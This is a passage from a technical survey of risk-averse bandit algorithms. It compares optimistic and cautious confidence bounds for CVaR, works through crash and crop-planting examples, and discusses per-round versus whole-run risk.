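$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_c^{c+\alpha} q_u(F_n)\, du ,$$

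where $F_n$ is the observed distribution and $q_u$ counts as $b$ for $u$ above 1. The learner disregards the worst share $c$ of its data and averages the next $\alpha$. Liang and Luo proved that no distribution within the band has a more favourable CVaR, so this is the tightest bound the band allows. They work with losses, where the same step moves the largest losses to the smallest possible value. Some other risk-averse methods take the unfavourable edge of the interval instead, and so avoid uncertain arms.

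The crash example shows how much exploration this can involve. Arm A always pays 1, and arm B pays 3 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ their CVaRs are 1 and −10. Suppose a run has $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, with $\delta = 1/T^2$, which gives $c = \sqrt{9.56/n}$, and B crashes in exactly a tenth of its pulls. Until B has about 956 pulls, $c$ is above 0.1, so the shift removes every crash and B's index is 3, the highest reward possible. After that the index is $3 - 130(0.1 - c)$, which falls below A's index of 1 at about 1,335 pulls. By then B has crashed about 133 times and the regret is about 14,700. In a real run the learner would often stop pulling B somewhat sooner, because an unlucky cluster of crashes can push B's index below 1.

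Tamkin and colleagues found that CVaR-UCB had about ten times less regret than U-UCB in experiments, but the bound they proved was the same for both:

$$\frac{4\ln(\sqrt{2}\,T)}{\alpha^2}\sum_{k}\frac{(b-a)^2}{\Delta_k} + 3\sum_k \Delta_k ,$$

where $a$ is the lowest possible reward and the sums run over the arms that are not the best. Liang and Luo closed part of this gap. In terms of rewards, their bound replaces the full range $b - a$ with the distance from $a$ to a quantile slightly above the tail. For an arm with uniformly distributed rewards, a tail share of 0.1 and a gap of 0.05, this makes the main term more than 50 times smaller. For arm B it changes nothing, because the reward just above the tail is 3, the top of the range. CVaR-UCB therefore gains most when an arm's bad outcomes shade gradually into its ordinary ones, and least when the arm either pays well or crashes.

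### How regret depends on the tail share

The bound for CVaR-UCB grows like $1/\alpha^2$ when the gaps are fixed, and like $1/\alpha$ in the worst case over all gaps. Wang and colleagues proved that the unavoidable worst-case growth is slower. For any $\alpha$ below 1/2 and any algorithm, there is a problem with $K$ arms and rewards of 0 or 1 in which expected regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{24e}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)T}{\alpha}},$$

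provided the run isn't very short. Going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.01$ therefore multiplies the order of the minimum regret by 10, whereas the CVaR-UCB guarantee grows by a factor of 100.

Their proof uses arms much like B. One arm pays 0 with probability $\alpha$ and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0. A second arm has a crash probability of $\alpha - \varepsilon$, which raises its CVaR to $\varepsilon/\alpha$. Each pull gives evidence of order $\varepsilon^2/\alpha$ for telling the two apart, so the learner needs about $1/(\alpha\Delta^2)$ pulls, where $\Delta = \varepsilon/\alpha$ is the CVaR gap. With a gap of 0.1, it has to distinguish a crash probability of 10% from one of 9% at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 1% from 0.9% at $\alpha = 0.01$. The second task takes about 11 times as many pulls.

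Wang and colleagues also gave an algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, that matches this rate up to logarithms. For each arm and each threshold $s$, the learner estimates the average shortfall below $s$ and subtracts a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha L}{n}} + \frac{L}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{KT}{\delta}.$$

Bernstein-UCB subtracts a margin from the shortfall, puts the result into the threshold formula, maximises over $s$, and plays the arm with the largest value. Subtracting the margin is optimistic because a smaller shortfall makes an arm look safer. In the crash example with $\delta = 0.01$, Bernstein-UCB would stop playing arm B after about 510 pulls, compared with 1,335 for CVaR-UCB.

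The difference comes from the $\sqrt{\alpha}$ in the margin. The CVaR-UCB band has the same width everywhere, so it has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the observed share of rewards below a given value is least certain, even though that share is much more precise near the bottom. Wang and colleagues still expect that CVaR-UCB may work better in practice when $\alpha$ is not close to zero.

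The guarantee for Bernstein-UCB is also weak at ordinary scales. With high probability, regret is at most

$$4L\sqrt{\frac{KT}{\alpha}} + \frac{16KL^2}{\alpha}.$$

For five arms, a million rounds, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 890,000, while the maximum possible regret is 1,000,000. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound exceeds this maximum, so it guarantees nothing.

Tamkin and colleagues had proposed a second algorithm, Brown-UCB, that reaches the same $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ rate when rewards have continuous distributions. Its margin lacks the $L/n$ term, so the algorithm may not be optimistic when a single value, such as the reward in a crash, has positive probability.

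The same restriction lasted longer in reinforcement learning, where a learner chooses an action in each of a series of states and the objective depends on the episode's total reward. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $N$ episodes, Wang and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{SAN}/\alpha$ for arbitrary distributions of total reward. They proved the smaller bound, $\sqrt{SAN/\alpha}$, only for continuous distributions whose density stays above some minimum. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed this condition without changing the algorithm.

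The earlier proof needed the condition because the shortfall has a small variance at the true quantile, but the algorithm uses an estimated threshold that may be far from it. Chen bounded the variance at the estimated threshold directly. The formula gives 0 at a threshold of 0, so it must give at least 0 at the threshold $s$ that the algorithm selects. The estimated shortfall is therefore at most $\alpha s$, and hence at most $\alpha$. The true average shortfall is then at most $\alpha$ plus the estimation error. The variance has the same bound, because the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never above its average. The learner doesn't need to find the quantile, which helps with distributions like that of the old arm B, rescaled so that the reward is 0 with probability exactly $\alpha$ and 1 otherwise. Every threshold from 0 to 1 then gives the same CVaR.

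The improvement applies to the leading term, which dominates when the number of episodes is large. The remaining terms still grow like $1/\alpha$. With ten states, five actions, ten steps per episode and $\alpha = 0.1$, the leading term starts to dominate only after about 2.5 billion episodes, ignoring logarithms and constants.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the confidence bound with a random draw. In each round, the learner draws a plausible reward distribution for each arm and plays the arm whose draw looks best. Draws for an arm with little data vary a lot, so that arm looks best often enough for the learner to explore it.

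*Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) applied this idea to a slightly different problem, in which the learner maximises the mean while limiting how often it plays arms with a poor CVaR. Its analysis covers only Gaussian rewards. In *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020), Baudry, Gautron and colleagues developed two methods that maximise CVaR itself without assuming a particular shape for the reward distribution.

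The first, M-CVTS, is for arms whose rewards come from a known, finite set of values. For each arm, the learner counts how often each value has occurred, adds one to every count, and draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those counts as parameters, which is the Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior. It then computes each arm's CVaR from the drawn probabilities and plays the arm with the largest CVaR.

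The second, B-CVTS, is for rewards with a known upper limit. For each arm, the learner keeps a list of all past rewards and adds one invented reward equal to the upper limit. In each round it gives the items random weights that sum to 1, with every combination equally likely, and computes the CVaR of the weighted list. The invented reward makes the learner try a new arm, and its influence fades as real rewards accumulate.

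In the crash example, suppose B has produced one crash in ten pulls. B looks better than A only if the crash gets a weight below about 1.5%, which happens in 14% of draws. After three crashes in 30 pulls, B looks better in 1% of draws, but the two optimistic indices would still choose it.

Baudry and colleagues also proved how much exploration is unavoidable. Consider any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ on every problem in a given class. For each arm $k$ that isn't the best,

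$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathcal{K}_k}, \qquad \mathcal{K}_k = \inf\{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_k, \nu') : \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\nu') \ge c^*\}.$$

Here $N_k(T)$ is the number of pulls of arm $k$ in $T$ rounds, $\nu_k$ is the arm's true distribution, $c^*$ is the CVaR of the best arm, and $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_k,\nu')$ is the average evidence one pull gives against the alternative $\nu'$. The learner has to rule out every distribution that would make arm $k$ at least as good as the best arm. The distribution that takes the most pulls to rule out determines the bound.

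For arm B, that alternative has a crash probability of about 1.5%, the level at which its CVaR would equal A's. Each pull of B then provides about 0.106 units of evidence, so the formula gives about 87 pulls over 10,000 rounds, compared with the 510 and 1,335 worked out above. The bound applies to very long runs, so 87 is only a rough guide for 10,000 rounds.

The two Thompson sampling methods, M-CVTS for finite sets of values and B-CVTS for continuous distributions, match the lower bound as $T$ grows. They were the first CVaR algorithms proven to do so. In an experiment with 30 arms and $\alpha = 0.05$, B-CVTS had an average regret of 211 after 10,000 rounds and 264 after 40,000. The regret of CVaR-UCB rose from 2,016 to 6,894 over the same period, so it was still exploring heavily at the end.

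Liang and Luo note that updating CVaR-UCB after each pull takes little computation, whereas B-CVTS has to store every reward and reweight the whole list in each round. Both algorithms need an upper limit on rewards, but the proof for B-CVTS also assumes that rewards can't be negative. Researchers have since extended CVaR Thompson sampling to tree search.

### Choosing a planting date

Baudry and colleagues tested the algorithms on a decision that small farmers face, when to plant maize that depends on rain. They used DSSAT, a crop simulator with more than 30 years of development behind it, and set it up for shallow, sandy soil with random weather based on historical records. The arms were four planting dates, numbered by day of the year. Estimates from a million simulated samples gave these average yields in kilograms per hectare:

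| Planting day | Worst 5% | Worst 20% | Worst 80% | All harvests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0 | 448 | 2,238 | 3,016 |
| 72 | 46 | 627 | 2,570 | 3,273 |
| 87 | 287 | 1,059 | 3,074 | 3,629 |
| 102 | 538 | 1,515 | 3,120 | 3,586 |

Day 87 has the highest mean, but day 102 is better at every tail share below 1 in the table. Switching from day 87 to day 102 lowers a farmer's average yield by about 1% but nearly doubles the average of the worst 5% of harvests.

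The next table gives the regret after 10,000 plantings, in tonnes per hectare, averaged over 1,040 runs. The column for random choice follows from the yields above.

| Tail share α | Random choice | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | B-CVTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,203 | 3,128 | 760 | 192 |
| 0.2 | 6,028 | 4,867 | 1,024 | 202 |
| 0.8 | 3,695 | 1,411 | 888 | 287 |

At a tail share of 0.05, U-UCB does barely better than picking dates at random, because after 10,000 rounds its margins are still too wide to separate the arms. B-CVTS has the lowest regret at every level. In other tests, setting the upper limit on yields too high had little effect on any of the algorithms, which is useful because the learner has to be given that limit.

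The experiment simulates a decision that a farmer makes once a season, so 10,000 rounds are possible only on a computer. It also assumes that each planting date's yield distribution stays fixed over time. Baudry and colleagues list the gradual effect of climate change on the best planting date among the open problems.

### Continuous choices

A dose or a price can take any value in a range, so a learner can't treat each value as a separate arm. Kernel bandits assume that similar choices, as measured by a function called the kernel, have similar rewards, so one observation also gives information about nearby choices. *Distributionally-Aware Kernelized Bandit Problems for Risk Aversion* gave upper-confidence kernel algorithms for CVaR and for a combination of mean and variance.

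Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, extended kernel bandits to another objective, cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice that replaces probabilities with subjective weights. They object that CVaR averages rare disasters with ordinary outcomes, as happens with arm B when it crashes in 1% of pulls. In the crash example, however, the two objectives rank the arms the same way. Under one of the weighting functions they discuss, a 1% chance of a crash gets a weight of about 8%. With that weighting, B is worth about −0.2 when it crashes in 10% of pulls and about 1.7 when it crashes in 1%, while A is worth 1 in both cases.

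The algorithm of Dey and colleagues keeps a set of mean-reward functions that fit the data and makes the choice with the highest prospect-theory value under any function in the set. Its regret grows at the same rate as that of a learner that maximises the mean.

This is consistent with the $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ factor for CVaR, because in their main result the learner already knows the distribution of the noise around each mean. It only has to learn how far that distribution is shifted up or down, and an error of $d$ in the mean changes the prospect-theory value by at most $2d$, while it would change CVaR by exactly $d$. The result therefore leaves out the difficult part of the CVaR problem, which is learning the shape of the tail. Dey and colleagues also analyse a learner that has to estimate the noise distribution, and its regret bound has an additional term for that estimation.

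### Which arms the learner explores

In the crash example, a learner that maximises the mean settles on B and explores A. If the averages match their true values, UCB1 with its margin scaled to the range of 13 pulls A about 1,800 times in 10,000 rounds. These pulls lower the expected total reward by about 1,260, or 0.7 each, but none of them can crash. A learner that maximises CVaR settles on A and explores B, so its exploration exposes it to the crashes it is meant to avoid.

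The UCB1 margin depends only on the number of pulls, so UCB1 keeps testing A even though every pull of A has returned exactly 1. Exploration in CVaR-UCB also depends on the observed rewards. After 12 pulls of A, shifting the band no longer changes A's index. B's index stays high for hundreds of pulls, because a small change in B's crash probability would greatly change its CVaR.

Once the CVaR-UCB learner drops B, it doesn't return. The band width here depends only on the length of the run and the number of pulls, so B's index stays fixed below 1. Over the whole run, the learner that maximises the mean pulls B about 8,200 times and observes about 820 crashes. The CVaR learner observes about 133, all before it settles on A, so it has much less data on B's tail, and none of it is recent.

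## Lower confidence bounds: optimism for losses, caution for rewards

A lower confidence bound can make a learner try uncertain arms or avoid them, depending on whether the outcomes are losses or rewards. Suppose two arms have the same estimated CVaR, but the learner has pulled one far less often. That arm has the wider confidence interval, so its lower bound is lower. A learner that minimises losses picks the arm with the smallest lower bound, which is the uncertain one, while a learner that maximises rewards picks the arm with the largest, which is the one it has pulled more often.

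Researchers use the abbreviation LCB for both the optimistic rule and the cautious one. Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, designed MV-LCB to minimise an arm's variance minus a multiple of its mean. Smaller values are better, so the lower bound is optimistic. Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, proposed MaRaB, a cautious rule for rewards, and warned readers in a footnote not to confuse its bound with the one in MV-LCB.

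| Outcomes | Bound | Learner prefers | Uncertain arms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | upper | largest | tried | UCB1, CVaR-UCB |
| Losses | lower | smallest | tried | Risk-LCB, MV-LCB |
| Rewards | lower | largest | avoided | MaRaB |
| Losses | upper | smallest | avoided | tests that a policy is safe |

### Risk-LCB

Risk-LCB, which Tan and colleagues present in their survey, is an optimistic rule for losses. The learner plays each arm once, and from then on plays the arm with the smallest value of

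$$\hat{\rho}_i - w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{L\sigma\left(32\sqrt{e \ln t} + 512\right)}{\sqrt{n_i}} .$$

Here $\hat{\rho}_i$ is the risk of the observed losses of arm $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of pulls used to compute it. The constant $L$ limits how much the risk can change per unit of Wasserstein distance, and equals $1/\alpha$ for CVaR. The constant $\sigma$ limits how heavy the tails of the losses can be, and 0.5 is always enough for losses between 0 and 1.

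The two terms in the margin come from one inequality. It applies only to errors of at least $512L\sigma/\sqrt{n_i}$, so the margin must be at least that large. Adding the logarithmic term reduces the probability of an error larger than the margin to the order of $t^{-4}$, as in UCB1.

The same index works for any risk measure that has such an $L$. Cumulative prospect theory does not always have one. If the weight of a probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p}$, raising the chance of receiving 1 from $\varepsilon$ to $4\varepsilon$ changes the value by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is $3\varepsilon$, so the ratio of the change in value to the distance exceeds any fixed limit when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

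Tan and colleagues proved that the expected regret of Risk-LCB after $T$ rounds with $K$ arms is at most

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \left( \frac{4\sigma^2L^2\left[32\sqrt{e\ln T}+512\right]^2}{\Delta_i} + 28K\Delta_i \right).$$

They define regret as if a larger risk value were better, and then point out that the algorithm minimises the risk value. *A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Alami, Mahfoud and Achab, 2023) restates the bound with $\Delta_i$ as the risk of arm $i$ minus the lowest risk, which matches the algorithm. The bound has the same form as the UCB1 bound, and through $L^2$ it contains the same factor $1/\alpha^2$ as the CVaR-UCB guarantee.

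### The width of the printed margin

The constants 32 and 512 are so large that the theorem has no practical content at ordinary horizons. Alami and colleagues, who combine Risk-LCB with a change-point detector, ran a synthetic experiment with five arms, 40,000 rounds, outcomes of 0 or 1 and a tail share of 0.45. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the printed margin at the end of such a run is

$$w = \frac{0.5}{0.45} \times \frac{172 + 512}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{760}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

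An arm that had received all 40,000 pulls would still have a margin of 3.8, although its CVaR must lie between 0 and 1. The 512 accounts for 2.8 of that margin.

With margins this wide, an arm's index depends almost entirely on its number of pulls, so the learner plays the arms nearly equally. Suppose one of the five arms has a CVaR 0.5 below that of the other four, a very large gap, and the estimates match the true values. By round 40,000, that best arm would have received about 22% of the pulls, compared with 20% under random choice. The margin falls to 1 only after about 613,000 pulls of one arm, and to 0.1 after about 67 million.

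The regret bound is just as loose. For a gap of 0.5, it is about 4.6 million per poor arm, but a learner that played a poor arm in all 40,000 rounds would have a regret of only 20,000. With two arms, the bound drops below the worst possible regret after about 2.5 million rounds if the gap is 1, the largest possible, and after about 270 million if it is 0.1. Tan and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. With five arms, it drops below the worst possible regret after about 13 million rounds.

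This problem comes from the loose concentration inequality, not from optimism. For the same 40,000 pulls and a similar confidence level, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of about 0.05, more than 70 times narrower. With that margin, a learner would stop pulling an arm with a gap of 0.5 after at most about 1,700 pulls. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their inequalities are probably larger than necessary. A programmer can replace 512 with a smaller constant and get a learner that works within 40,000 rounds, but the printed theorem no longer applies to it.

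### MaRaB

Galichet and colleagues had in mind problems in which exploration is dangerous, such as robots that can damage themselves and energy systems that incur huge losses when supply runs short. In the Multi-Armed Risk-Aware Bandit (MaRaB), the learner estimates each arm's CVaR as the average of its lowest $\lceil \alpha n_i \rceil$ rewards, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. It plays the arm with the largest value of

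$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_i - C\sqrt{\frac{\ln \lceil \alpha t \rceil}{\lceil \alpha n_i \rceil}} .$$

The constant $C$ sets how cautious the learner is. If two arms have the same estimate, the learner chooses the one it has played more often. Galichet and colleagues compare this to trust in business, where people favour partners they know because dealing with strangers is risky.

A learner that follows this rule does explore at first. Until an arm has more than $1/\alpha$ pulls, its estimated CVaR is its lowest reward so far. This estimate can only fall, so the learner switches once another arm's lowest reward is higher. During this phase $\lceil \alpha n_i \rceil$ equals 1 for every arm, so all arms have the same margin and $C$ has no effect. The rule becomes cautious when one arm gets a second observation in its tail, which shrinks that arm's margin and gives it an advantage over the rest.

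The theory covers only the first phase. Galichet and colleagues analysed a simpler rule, MIN, which always plays the arm with the highest minimum reward so far. They proved that its regret, measured in mean reward, grows logarithmically under two conditions. The arm with the highest minimum must also have the highest mean, and each arm's chance of giving a reward within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum must be at least $h\varepsilon$ for some constant $h$. The lowest of $n$ rewards then lies more than $\varepsilon$ above the true minimum with probability at most $e^{-hn\varepsilon}$. For $h = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound falls to 5% after 300 pulls, whereas the corresponding bound for an average takes 15,000.

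MIN works because it is optimistic. The lowest observed reward is never below the true minimum, so the learner can only overestimate a poor arm, and it corrects the error by playing that arm. The proof therefore doesn't show that subtracting a margin is safe. The proof's main assumption also fails for an arm like B in the crash example, which has the higher mean but the lower minimum.

Galichet and colleagues ran experiments with 20 arms and 2,000 or 4,000 rounds. On problems built to satisfy the assumptions, MIN found the best arm after 50 rounds, and MaRaB did about as well for a wide range of $C$. They then generated 1,000 problems with more variety. UCB had the lowest regret when its own constant was well tuned, and MaRaB's regret was slightly higher. MaRaB beat a method that explores all arms equally and then commits to one in about 70% of the problems, although MaRaB's worst results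 were worse. On two representative problems, MaRaB also had fewer very low rewards than that method, because MaRaB has no phase in which it must try every arm equally often.

Another test used a battery that stores energy and releases it when demand is high. The arms were 20 fixed strategies for running the battery, each with 117 recorded outcomes. MaRaB again had slightly more regret than well-tuned UCB, but slightly better results among the low rewards. MIN gave the same results as MaRaB.

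These experiments support CVaR as an objective more than they support caution. The tuned value of $C$ on the 1,000 problems was 0.001, which keeps the margin below 0.003 for rewards between 0 and 1. At that setting the learner is almost greedy, meaning it plays whichever arm has the best estimate. MV-LCB had the highest regret, but its margin was about 1.9 for an arm with 100 pulls, while the quantity it minimises has a range of only 2. Risk-LCB had the same problem, so MV-LCB's result is weak evidence against optimism. Galichet and colleagues also measured regret in mean reward throughout, and left the analysis of MaRaB's CVaR regret to later work.

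### A learner that never goes back

Galichet and colleagues acknowledge that MaRaB does not guarantee that the learner will return to an arm whose first rewards were poor. The crash example shows how harmful this can be. Arm A always pays 1. Arm B pays 3 but crashes to −10 in 1% of pulls, so its CVaR at a tail share of 0.1 is 1.7, which makes it the better arm. Let $C = 1$.

The learner plays each arm once and then stays with B until B crashes. Suppose the first crash comes at B's 25th pull. The estimated CVaR of B is now the average of its three lowest rewards, $(-10 + 3 + 3)/3 \approx -1.3$, and subtracting the margin gives an index of about −1.9. Arm A has one pull and an index of about −0.05, so the learner switches to A.

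The learner never switches back to B. As it keeps playing A, A's margin shrinks and A's index approaches 1. B still has 25 pulls and the same estimate, so its index slowly falls as $\ln \lceil \alpha t \rceil$ rises. With an optimistic index, the same logarithm would raise B's index until the learner tried B again.

A crash in any of B's first 40 pulls has the same effect, and about a third of runs have such a crash. The learner then loses 0.7 in CVaR in every remaining round. Averaged over all runs, regret eventually grows by at least 0.23 per round, so it is linear in $T$.

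Drift makes this much worse, because the learner no longer has to be unlucky to miss the better arm. If B crashes in 10% of pulls at the start of the run, the learner abandons it within 40 pulls in more than 98% of runs, and so misses any later improvement.

The learner can also stay too long with an arm that gets worse. If B crashed at least once in its first ten pulls, which happens in 65% of runs when the crash probability is 10%, its estimate stays at −10. The learner would then still prefer A if A's reward dropped from 1 to −9, even if B had stopped crashing.

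Forgetting old data doesn't make a cautious learner return to an ignored arm. As the arm's old data are dropped, its confidence margin widens. The wider margin raises the arm's index in sliding-window UCB, which brings the learner back, but it lowers a cautious index and makes a return even less likely. A cautious learner needs another mechanism for returning, such as forced exploration.

### When a single mistake is too expensive

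Optimistic exploration is acceptable in the crash example because the loss from a crash is known and limited. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies problems in which a single mistake can cause an arbitrarily large loss. In each round, the learner sees an input, such as a description of the current situation, and decides whether to commit to an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while committing gives a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The learner observes the reward for committing only if it commits.

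The inputs are points in a space of $n$ dimensions, and the origin represents the familiar conditions for which the policy was developed. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has a positive expected reward at the origin and that the expected reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Inputs near the origin therefore can't be disastrous.

The first impossibility result concerns input distributions for which the average distance from the origin is infinite. Let the reward for committing be $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance of input $x$ from the origin. A learner that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret, however well it plays afterward. Most bandit algorithms fail in this way because they start by trying every option once.

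The second result limits what caution can achieve. If every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is also the number of rounds, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. The reward for committing might be 1 everywhere, or it might be $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, and the learner can only find out by committing. Doing so adds $LT - 1$ to its regret if the reward is $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, while never committing leads to regret of $T$ if the reward is 1.

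Liaw and Plaut's algorithm combines caution with optimism:

1. The learner always abstains on inputs farther than about $\ln T$ from the origin.
2. It divides the region inside this limit into small cubes and tracks the average reward for committing in each.
3. It commits in a cube unless the upper confidence bound on the reward there is negative.

Step 1 is cautious and doesn't depend on any data. Step 3 is optimistic, since the learner keeps committing until it has good evidence of harm. With cubes of side $T^{-1/(n+2)}$, expected regret is of order

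$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}} (\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,P(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T),$$

treating $L$ and the noise level as constants. The exponent is 2/3 in one dimension and 11/12 in ten. The last term is the cost of abstaining on distant inputs, and for any fixed input distribution it grows more slowly than $T$. A learner that always abstains loses at most $T$, and even in one dimension the first term is larger than that until about 24 million rounds, leaving constants aside.

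Simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds gave better results than the bound suggests. Liaw and Plaut compared their algorithm with a version of UCB1 that also divides the inputs into small regions. UCB1 did well when the reward for committing was always 1, and when the reward was $1 - |x|$ and the inputs followed a normal distribution. It did very badly with the second reward function when the inputs came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations of reward function and input distribution. However, at 500,000 rounds, about 5% of the Cauchy inputs lie outside the trusted region, so the learner's caution loses it about 24,000 in reward if the reward for committing is always 1.

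The case for caution depends on losses being arbitrarily large and a safe action always being available. The analysis also assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, and Liaw and Plaut list drifting inputs among the problems for future work.

### Safety margins around out-of-date estimates

When rewards drift, a cautious learner can misjudge the arm it trusts as well as the arms it avoids. Suppose an arm has crashed ten times in 1,000 pulls. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bound on its crash probability is about 2.4%. If the true probability then jumps to 10%, it is about four times the bound. Raising the confidence level to 99.9999% increases the bound to only 3.5%, because the confidence margin accounts for the limited number of observations but not for a change in the distribution they came from.

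Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, address one form of this problem, in which the learner causes the shift by updating its own policy. In each round the learner has a set of candidate policies and wants to deploy one whose expected loss is below a fixed limit, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$. It estimates the loss $\hat{\ell}(\lambda)$ of each candidate $\lambda$ from past data and adds a margin $q$. It then deploys only a candidate with

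$$\hat{\ell}(\lambda) + q \le \text{limit},$$

or a known safe policy if none qualifies. This is an upper bound on losses, so it is cautious.

Guo and colleagues first correct the estimate by reweighting past losses to match the candidate policy, because earlier policies chose different actions from those the candidate would choose. The weights also account for each earlier policy's dependence on the data before it. Guo and colleagues then add the margin, which they estimate by simulation. It covers the largest underestimate across all candidates at once, because a learner that searches many candidates tends to find one whose loss looks low by luck.

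Guo and colleagues compared their method with Learn-then-Test (LTT), which tests each candidate with inequalities that assume all data come from one fixed distribution. LTT was very conservative, staying within the limit in close to 100% of runs even when $\delta = 0.4$ allowed it to fail in 40%. They report that it may still fail when the distribution shifts, because it doesn't account for the shift. Their method had the lowest risk of the methods in the main comparison on three tasks: diagnosing breast cancer, choosing stocks and answering safety questions. It earned less reward than the others on diagnosis and question answering.

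The guarantee holds only as the number of rounds grows without limit, and it requires the learner's policies to stabilize over time. It also assumes that the situations the learner faces, and the losses that follow from each action, keep the same distribution. If the environment drifts, reweighting the old data requires knowing how the distribution has changed.

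## Risk in each round or risk over the whole run

A learner that maximises the mean can judge each round separately or judge all its rewards together, and the result is the same, because the average of the rounds' means is the mean of the pooled rewards. With CVaR, the two approaches can lead to different choices. Per-round CVaR averages the CVaRs of the arms that the learner plays. Whole-run CVaR pools the rewards from all rounds and averages the worst share of the pool. If $F_t$ is the distribution of the arm played in round $t$, the two objectives are

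$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t\Big).$$

### Pooling never raises CVaR

Whole-run CVaR is never higher than the average per-round CVaR. The worst tenth of the rewards from each round, taken together, make up a tenth of the pooled rewards, and their average can't be lower than the average of the pool's own worst tenth.

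The threshold formula gives a short proof. For a fixed threshold $s$, the quantity $g_s(F) = s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_F[(s-X)^+]$ is an average over outcomes, so its value for the pool is the average of its values for the rounds. CVaR is the maximum of $g_s$ over $s$, and therefore

$$\max_s \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} g_s(F_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max_s g_s(F_t) .$$

The left side has one threshold for the whole run, while the right side has a separate one for each round. This inequality means that the CVaR of rewards is convex in the distribution.

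Convexity is compatible with the benefits of diversification, because diversification lowers risk by combining outcomes within a round, and switching arms between rounds doesn't do that. In the earlier example of two bonds that never default together, the CVaR of the loss is 60 for either bond. Putting half the money into each lowers it to 50. Alternating between the bonds still leaves a 6% chance of losing 100 in every round, so the CVaR of the pooled losses stays at 60.

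Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, studied whole-run CVaR for arms that don't change. They apply CVaR to the rewards the learner receives and point out that the ideal policy may switch arms even in a run of two rounds. With a tail share of 0.1, the CVaR of two rewards is the lower one. Suppose one arm always pays 2 and another pays 0, 2 or 12 with equal probability. Playing either arm twice gives an expected lower reward of 2. A learner can raise this to about 2.22 by starting with the variable arm, staying with it after a 12 and switching to the steady arm after a 2.

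Luck matters less in a long run, so the pooled rewards closely resemble a mixture of the arms' distributions, weighted by how often the learner plays each arm. Because CVaR is convex in the reward distribution, no mixture beats the best single arm. Cassel and colleagues proved that always playing this arm is optimal in the limit, so per-round and whole-run CVaR have the same ideal policy when the arms' distributions don't change.

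They also bounded the whole-run regret of their algorithm, U-UCB, for arms with light tails. Divided by the number of rounds, this regret is at most of order $K\sqrt{\ln(KT)/T}$. The bound improves to $K^2\ln(KT)/T$ if the distribution functions aren't flat at the $\alpha$-quantile. The crash-prone arm from the earlier example, which pays either 3 or −10, fails this condition if its crash probability is exactly 0.1. Over 10,000 pulls, its number of crashes has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30. With 1,000 or more crashes, the CVaR is −10, but with fewer, some rewards of 3 enter the worst tenth and raise it. The expected whole-run CVaR is therefore about −9.84, and its distance from −10 shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

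### When today's best arm depends on the future

Drift can make the two objectives disagree even in a long run. Suppose the tail share is 0.5 and the run has two equally long phases. In phase one, arm A gives a reward of 1, and arm B gives 0.9 or 10 with equal probability. In phase two, every arm gives 100.

In phase one, A has the better per-round CVaR, 1 against 0.9. But the rewards of 100 fill the top half of the pool, so the worst half contains exactly the phase-one rewards. These average 1 if the learner plays A and $(0.9 + 10)/2 = 5.45$ if it plays B, so B is better for whole-run CVaR. If every arm pays −100 in phase two instead, the phase-two rewards fill the worst half, and the choice in phase one does not affect whole-run CVaR.

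| Reward in phase two | Whole-run CVaR with A in phase one | With B in phase one | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.45 | B |
| 5 | 1 | 2.95 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | A |
| −100 | −100 | −100 | no difference |

The common threshold explains this pattern. In each round, the best policy for a given $s$ plays the arm with the smallest expected shortfall below $s$. That arm is A when $s$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and B when $s$ is higher. Under whole-run CVaR, $s$ depends on the rewards of every round, including those still to come.

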